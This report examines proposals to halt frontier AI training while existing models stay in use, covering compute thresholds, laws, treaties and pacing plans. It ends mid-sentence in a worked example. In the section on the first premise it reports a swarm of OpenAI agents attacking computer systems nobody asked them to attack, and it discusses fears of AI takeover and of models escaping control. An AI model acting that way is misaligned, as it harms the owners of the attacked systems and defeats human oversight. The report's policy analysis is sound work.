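# Halting frontier AI training while existing models stay in use: does it reduce catastrophic and national-security risk?

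## What would it mean to stop training but keep inference running?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is computation that sets or changes the weights. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a question or write software, without changing the weights. A training halt is a rule that forbids training models beyond a set level of computing power or capability. Several proposals would combine a training halt with permission to keep running existing models. This combination ("the separation") would keep today's AI services working while nobody built stronger models.

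Training and inference use largely the same chips, often in the same buildings, so the easiest way to distinguish them is to follow the history of a single model.

### The life of a model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached. To build one, a developer chooses a network design and collects an enormous body of text and other data. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. This process repeats across trillions of words, on thousands of linked chips, for weeks or months.

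A pretrained model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training shapes its skills and conduct. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Post-training counts as training because it changes the weights, but reinforcement learning is a mixed case because the attempts themselves are inference.

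The developer's staff often use a model before anyone outside the company does. They test it and use it for coding and research. All of this is inference, which leaves the weights unchanged. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), treats this internal use as a possible source of danger in itself. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, according to the online copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

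Inference increases greatly once a model is released to customers. Users send requests to servers that hold copies of the weights, and processing a request does not change those weights. When a chatbot refers to last week's conversation, software has usually added saved notes to its input, and the weights are unchanged.

Some developers also publish a model's weights, which makes the model open-weight. Publishing copies the weights without changing them, but afterward anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A training halt therefore has to account for many more possible trainers than the few companies that can pretrain a frontier model.

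### Compute, and how it got into the law

Compute is computing power, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the compute that goes into a model to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's rating in operations per second then corresponds to the car's speed.

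Engineers use a rule of thumb for the amounts. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token of training text (a token is a word or part of a word), and inference takes about two per weight for every token that the model reads or writes. Training costs more because the program must also work backwards through the network to find out how each weight contributed to the error. An invented example gives the scale. A model with 500 billion weights and 33 trillion tokens of training text needs

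6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

A training run of about 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days on 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The same model needs about 10^15 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, so the training run uses as much compute as about 100 billion answers. A service that gave a billion answers a day would pass that total in about a hundred days, and from then on inference would have used more compute than training.

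Lawmakers chose training compute as their measure for practical reasons. It tracks performance, because a model's prediction error falls in a fairly regular way as developers increase compute, data and the number of weights together. A developer can estimate the compute before a run starts, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that others can verify it afterwards. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas big clusters of chips are easier to find and to withhold. A single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

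A model's training compute gives a fair idea of its general level but a poorer one of its particular abilities. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and the ability then seemed to appear rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from how tests score answers. Either way, a regulator who knows only a model's training compute can't reliably tell whether it can, for instance, help someone make a pathogen.

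In late 2026, the law relies mainly on two thresholds. One is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026), and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

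SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with the same compute threshold, which comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order.

None of these laws stops a training run just because it crosses the threshold. The three state laws require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found no substantive standard in California law that a frontier model must meet before release. That may change, because on 18 November the state announced next steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor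 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

The thresholds are becoming outdated in some respects. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 FLOP when the executive order adopted that threshold. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. One reason is the falling cost of training. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that a 10^26 run would go from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold and that the European Commission had not committed to raising it, although the Act allows it to. In September, *Beyond Training*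 (Ansari, 2026) still listed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP as in force.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major regulation assumes that ever larger pretraining runs are the main source of new capability, and that recent events have undermined this assumption. Similarly, Ansari points out that the EU, British and former US federal regimes are all triggered by training compute and place no obligations on inference. SB 53, which Ansari's comparison leaves out, is a partial exception because it imposes duties on internal use, but it is also triggered by training compute.

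These faults are tolerable in a disclosure law. If the threshold is somewhat misplaced, a few companies file unnecessary reports, or a few that should file don't. Every such error would be much more serious if a rule used the same threshold to ban training.

### Four possible rules

A government can restrict training, use, both, or neither. Halting training while existing models stay in use restricts training only. The AI Act's bans on systems that manipulate people or score them unfairly restrict use only, since they apply however much compute went into the model. A government could restrict both, for example by halting training and also withdrawing the most dangerous existing models from the public. The American state laws come close to restricting neither, because they require frontier developers to disclose information but leave companies free to train and sell models.

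Restricting training only can itself mean quite different things.

A complete halt forbids all further training of the models it covers. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions SB 11, a California bill of December 2026 that would impose an outright moratorium. Taken literally, a complete halt would prevent a developer from retraining a model to stop it from giving dangerous advice. The rule would need an exception for repairs, and inspectors would have to tell repairs from improvements.

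A compute ceiling allows any training below a fixed number of operations, and the proposed international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence would set one. How much a ceiling restricts training depends on which compute counts. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the AI Act also counts the generation of synthetic training data. If only the final pretraining run counted, a company could pretrain to just below the ceiling and then continue with reinforcement learning indefinitely. A fixed ceiling also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, after three years and four doublings, a run of 10^25 FLOP would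 achieve what 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP achieves today.

The third version is a cap on the share of compute a company may use for development. SB 27, another of the California bills that Mowshowitz describes, would set proportional limits on AI research and development. A cap would slow training but not stop it. Under a 30 percent cap, a company with a million chips could use 300,000 of them for development, and if it grew to three million chips, it could use 900,000. Enforcing the cap would also require sorting all of a company's computation by purpose, but research involves a good deal of inference, since experiments run models as well as train them.

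Only the first two versions are strictly training halts, and the ceiling counts as one only while someone keeps lowering it as algorithms improve.

### Two kinds of risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death or comparable damage because people misuse it or it escapes human control. SB 53 defines it in law as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Many advocates of a halt fear far more than 50 casualties, up to human extinction.

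National-security risk is the chance that a state becomes less able to protect its people, territory and institutions from hostile states and armed groups. It overlaps heavily with catastrophic risk. Biden's executive order named weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyber operations and the evasion of human control as threats to security, and SB 53 lists much the same dangers. But national security also depends on how a state compares with its rivals, so a state can become less secure without any accident or attack, just because an adversary's AI has overtaken its own. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which covers most of what an army or an intelligence service might do with a model.

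One measure can therefore lower one of the two risks and raise the other. Suppose one country halts frontier training and its main rival continues. Catastrophic risk probably falls somewhat, because fewer developers are working towards systems they might fail to control. But after a year or two, the rival's models may find flaws in the first country's power grid faster than that country's models can help repair them. Suppose instead that the first country rushes a new model to its cyber-defence agency, skipping three months of safety testing to get there before its rival. It is then less exposed to the rival, but more likely to have deployed something it cannot control.

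### What the separation depends on

Stopping training while keeping inference running works only if three conditions hold. First, finished models have to stay roughly as capable as they are now. Users can make a model more capable without changing its weights, by giving it better tools or letting it use far more compute on each task, and if those gains are large, a training halt limits capabilities much less than it seems to. Second, inspectors have to be able to tell training from inference, on chips that do both and in data centres whose owners may want to hide what they are running. Otherwise the rule constrains only those who choose to comply. Third, the harm that existing models can do has to be tolerable, or other safeguards have to contain it. If these models are too dangerous to leave in use, that is a reason to restrict inference as well, because a training halt does not withdraw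 them.

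## Who has proposed this, and in what form?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, without asking anyone to stop using GPT-4. Later proposals are much more specific. Some would stop frontier training or ration the compute for it. Others, mostly from AI companies, would let training continue more slowly.

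### A treaty with a low ceiling

The strictest of the detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In November 2025 its staff published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to postpone AI far smarter than people at every mental task until someone knows how to build it safely, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its Executive Council, and other countries would join over time.

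The treaty bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need the coalition's approval, and smaller runs don't. To get approval, a developer submits the training code and an estimate of the total compute. If officials don't reply within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, although officials can extend that deadline. They can also ask for copies of the model during the run and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The Executive Council can, by a two-thirds vote, make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

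Post-training has a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. Without that limit, the owner of an existing model could keep improving it in runs of up to 10^24 FLOP. The limit still allows repairs. Fine-tuning the hypothetical 500-billion-weight model from the previous section on a billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. If officials counted that run by itself, the developer would not need approval.

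To enforce these limits, governments would locate existing AI chips through mandatory reporting, sales records, electricity use and intelligence work, gather them into monitored facilities, and track each new chip from the factory. Monitors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. But their ceiling is far below the frontier. About 80 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could perform 10^24 operations in a year, so governments would have to track clusters much smaller than those used to train frontier models.

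The treaty would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers would help enforce these restrictions. Countries that did not join would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt a superintelligence project if necessary.

Under the treaty, people could go on using current AI. The MIRI team concede that it would mean giving up some benefits of better AI, end the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also accept that inspections could leak secrets and that the treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more.

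The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP may be too low. It is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and the 100,000-chip cluster in the previous section's example would reach it in about seven hours. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The treaty would therefore forbid anyone to train a new model with as much compute as models that anyone can already download. If those models are safe enough to leave in use, a new one of the same quality seems unlikely to add danger.

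The MIRI team reply that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and that setting the ceiling too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect a run of 10^24 FLOP to produce much better models in future than it does now. At the pace of algorithmic progress quoted earlier, a run at the ceiling eighteen months from now would match a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is DeepSeek-R1's scale. This is a good argument for a low ceiling if algorithms keep improving, but the treaty's research limits are meant to slow that improvement, and the better they worked, the weaker the argument would be. The team treat both thresholds as open to negotiation and later revision.

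### Pausing or rationing frontier training

In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", proposed several versions of a training halt that leaves existing models in use. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July, sets out a plan to control the speed of AI development by international agreement. The plan begins with a worldwide pause on training, during which inspectors verify that AI chips are doing only inference.

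Later that month, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, but did not ask for a halt.

A week later, the AI Futures Project described four options for the United States to act alone in *How to pace the US frontier*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the options tentative because they had worked on them for less than a week. They believe the government could already make US companies slow down with almost no preparation.

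The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally. Lifland and colleagues offer it only as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. One way to enforce the pause would be to make companies use all their compute on inference for outside customers. This rule would separate training from use more completely than any other proposal, but it goes beyond a training halt because companies could not use their own models for research either. Taken literally, it would also leave no compute for testing or repairing the models.

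Their second option sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for "transparent" safety work. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, including training better models. Auditors would check that the company published all the code and outputs from the 25 percent, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to decide whether a project counted as safety research. A company has little reason to develop a valuable new training method in work that its competitors can read. The government would also measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the shares accordingly.

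The third option, an alternative to the second, limits which models may help with AI research. A company could keep training new models, but could use only those that had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, to help build the next. The fourth option limits risk directly. For instance, independent assessors might hold each company below a 1 percent chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe. The group considers this the best rule in principle, but also the most vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government, because estimates of such risks are subjective.

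In November the group published a more developed version of the compute limits, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which would begin with disclosure. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify the totals. In the paper's sample disclosure for a hypothetical company, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research, 19 percent to serving customers, 4 percent to other research and 4 percent to programs that watch for misuse, while 7 percent is idle.

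The next step is to limit the share for capabilities research to, for example, 15 percent and move the rest to customers and safety work. Capabilities research includes training, experiments, data preparation and any internal inference that serves them. A project that improves both safety and capabilities counts entirely as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define the category precisely and that many cases will be borderline.

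They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the time to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A or the MIRI treaty. Like any proportional limit, the cap would weaken as companies bought more chips. If total compute grew a little more than fourfold, the growth would cancel the cut from 64 to 15 percent.

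These domestic rules need the cooperation of the government or the companies, but four nonprofits are seeking a similar result in court. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reported that the nonprofits want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into such systems. Under such an order, the companies could presumably keep selling their existing models.

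### Slower training without a halt

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI development to slow down but opposes stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He wants Congress to require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model and submit it to outside testing. Companies would also have to give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block any release, or even any training run inside a company, that posed an unacceptable risk.

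The part of his plan that would most directly slow development is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. This is almost the reverse of halting training while existing models stay in use, because training remains legal and the rule temporarily forbids one kind of inference. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

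Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well its conduct matches what its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

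The effect on when dangerous AI arrives may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) ran these measures through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay and the later run can start with better methods. Lifland thinks this figure is a slight underestimate. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every improvement in a model, postponed the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide ranges from one group's model, but they suggest that restricting how companies use new models matters more than a short delay in one pretraining run.

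Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei's essay says little about international agreement and seems to assume that careful companies and domestic law can achieve most of what is needed. Amodei would block models that reach a given level of capability without matching improvements in safety, whereas Lifland prefers to cap research compute because people will always dispute whether a model is safe enough.

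OpenAI's leaders also want to keep building. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but favor limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A week earlier, the company's chief scientist had suggested a specific kind of limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposes that developers compare their models by how well they predict text after pretraining.

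Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that really comes next, and the loss is the average of −log p over all the tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and better predictions lower both. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports OpenAI's loss figures for its own models, which fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token has risen from about 37 to 45 percent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

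OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that developers promise not to train models below an agreed loss until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a "concrete milestone", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Altman backed the idea. Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be, when it should begin, or who would judge whether a company has crossed it. If the limit and the judge were specified, the promise would amount to a temporary halt on stronger pretraining. One advantage over a compute ceiling is that better algorithms would not make the limit less restrictive.

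The main weakness is that the limit covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have permitted nearly all of that progress. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of text and changed how its models divide text into tokens.

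Companies could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and the model would pass any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the limit because it would slow development somewhat and developers could amend it later.

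### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What it stops or limits | What continues | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10^24 FLOP, post-training above 10^23 FLOP, some research | Use of current models; smaller training runs, with approval above 10^22 FLOP | A coalition led by the US and China |
| Plan A, opening phase | Training, worldwide | Inference | International inspectors |
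| All compute to customers (Lifland and colleagues) | Training and internal use | Use by outside customers | The US government |
| Minimum shares (Lifland and colleagues) | Other work above about 5% of compute | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety work | The US government, through outside auditors |
| Compute reallocation (Larsen and Dean) | Capabilities research above 15% of compute | Use by customers, safety work, some training | Companies with an independent auditor; possibly law later |
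| Nonprofits' lawsuit (Public Citizen) | More capable systems; autonomous AI research into them | Models already on sale | A California court |
| Amodei's plan | Models that pose unacceptable risk; use of stronger new models in AI research for 60–90 days | Other training and use | The US government, with outside testers and evaluators |
| Pretraining-loss limit (Pachocki) | Pretraining past an agreed loss | Post-training and use | Nobody named |

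### The charge of regulatory capture

Even the milder proposals have met resistance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios report "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. Anthropic is one of the companies the plan would regulate, and a large company can more easily afford risk assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators than a small one.

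Other parts of the plan fit the accusation less well. The waiting period applies to models significantly stronger than earlier ones, so it falls mainly on the leading companies, including Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports him on both points but calls even the safety standard Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate".

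A halt that left existing models in use would be more open to Sacks's objection than Amodei's plan is. The companies with the best models could keep selling them, while the law would forbid anyone else to train a better one. Under the MIRI treaty, a newcomer normally couldn't match them either, because the best existing models took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. A percentage cap would restrict newcomers less but still favor larger companies. At 15 percent, a company with ten times as many chips as its competitor would keep ten times as much compute for research.

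## Why might a training halt reduce the risk of catastrophe?

People who favor a training halt give various reasons for it, but most of their arguments share four premises:

1. The worst outcomes need capabilities beyond those of today's models.
2. New training is the main source of such capabilities.
3. People understand a model in wide use better than one that nobody has built yet.
4. Researchers and governments can use the time gained to make later models safer.

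Premises 1 and 2 together imply that a halt prevents the worst outcomes while it lasts. Premise 3 is a reason to treat existing models more leniently than new ones. Premise 4 is a reason to expect that a halt would also reduce danger after it ends.

### Premise 1: the worst outcomes need stronger models

Scher and colleagues expect disasters such as wars, large cyberattacks and new biological weapons to become more likely as AI improves, but think humanity would probably survive them. They worry most about an AI capable enough to take control from humanity permanently. The expert opinion they cite also concerns systems much stronger than today's. In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if someone develops AI that outperforms people at every task.

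Amodei (2026) gives an example much closer to the present in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the one discussed above. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, but did little damage. Amodei thinks that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible on a similar timescale and has called for a pause.

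These are informed judgments, not measurements, and they support the premise much better for loss of control than for misuse. A terrorist wouldn't need a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 defines. Mowshowitz thinks safeguards in practice solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train its safeguards away.

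### Premise 2: new training is the main source of new capabilities

The newest evidence is that OpenAI's pretraining loss is falling faster. Cotra and Denain of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a new model assigns to the correct next token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent (e^0.156 ≈ 1.17).

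The cause of the change is uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once, with a lot of spare compute. If so, the recent pace reflects OpenAI catching up and won't necessarily continue. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change is an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out. Two broader indices of capability show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. A model can therefore become much better at predicting the next token without improving as much at long tasks.

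If gw is right, the pace may drop back. Even so, the two years of research did not improve OpenAI's models until the company used that research to train a model.

Post-training also matters, as the similar losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 indicate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which also counts as training.

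The cause of other gains is less clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found that progress sped up on most of its measures when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But developers increased both reinforcement learning and the compute spent on each answer in the same few months, so the timing doesn't show whether training or inference caused the speedup. One measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Some of the recent progress may therefore depend on giving models more attempts and outside tools, which a training halt would still allow.

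Better data also makes training more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with many combinations of the public training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times more efficient and newer recipes 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 44 times less compute than in 2019 to reach the same result. The experiment used a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, so the figures may not hold at the frontier. A halt on training that didn't also cover collecting and cleaning data would let developers accumulate better data for a stronger model.

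### How fast is training moving the frontier?

Premise 2 becomes more urgent if each new model helps to train the next. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecasting model had implied less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

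The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without its AI ones. Their simple projections range from mid-2027 to mid-2028, depending on which trend they extend. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

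Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks they have changed their views too much in response to one report from METR. The report did not rule out that Anthropic had greatly increased the compute it uses for experiments. If that compute grew at twice its usual rate, one model of AI progress predicts a 1.24-fold speed-up with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli also distrusts the informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Tadepalli adds that METR's report offers no evidence that AI that excels at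 AI research would soon lead to AI that excels at everything else.

Tadepalli's case against the 2027 date seems strong, particularly on the polls, but it weakens the argument for a halt less. If experiments account for much of the acceleration, a sufficiently broad halt would restrict them, because they are largely training runs or preparations for training runs. Rejecting the 2027 date changes how soon a halt would have to begin.

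### Premise 3: people understand a model in wide use better than a future one

A service that handles a billion conversations a day exposes common faults quickly, since even a fault that appears in one conversation in a million would turn up a thousand times a day. But developers have only forecasts for a model that nobody has trained. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, remarked in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that nobody predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss.

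Wide use provides much less evidence about rare disasters. If a model has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the average wait for one is 200 years, so a few years without incident barely distinguish that model from a safe one. Testing also has limits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models are becoming harder to measure.

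Outsiders also know little about how companies build their models. A METR researcher who helped assess the risks inside AI companies writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to tie each question to a specific risk and could not just ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what METR published. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

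The word "existing" is also ambiguous, because it could include finished models that have not been released. OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model stronger than anything the company has released. If a halt permitted the use of all finished models, OpenAI could release that model the next day, even though the public would have no experience with it. Premise 3 supports leaving a model in use only if many people have already used it, so a halt needs a separate rule for finished but unreleased models.

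### Premise 4: people can use the time gained

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. This argument applies at least as well to a halt.

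A halt of a year or two may be too short, since Lifland thinks many years are needed even if AI helps with the safety research. Governments are also slow. Amodei (2026) says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses.

How much time a halt gains depends mainly on who joins. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Six months is enough to fix some security holes and run many experiments, but hardly enough to pass a law, let alone set up an inspectorate.

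Companies might also spend the time on other things, since a halt by itself does not require them to move researchers to safety work. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that developers could look for better ways to train while pretraining is limited. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article reprinted from The Conversation, suggests that the leading companies could use a pause to recover the cost of their existing models. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small but more encouraging example. RogerDearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym's post about the delay, points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

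### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that existing models carry a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If training continues, new models add 1 percentage point in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. The chance of getting through all three years without a catastrophe is

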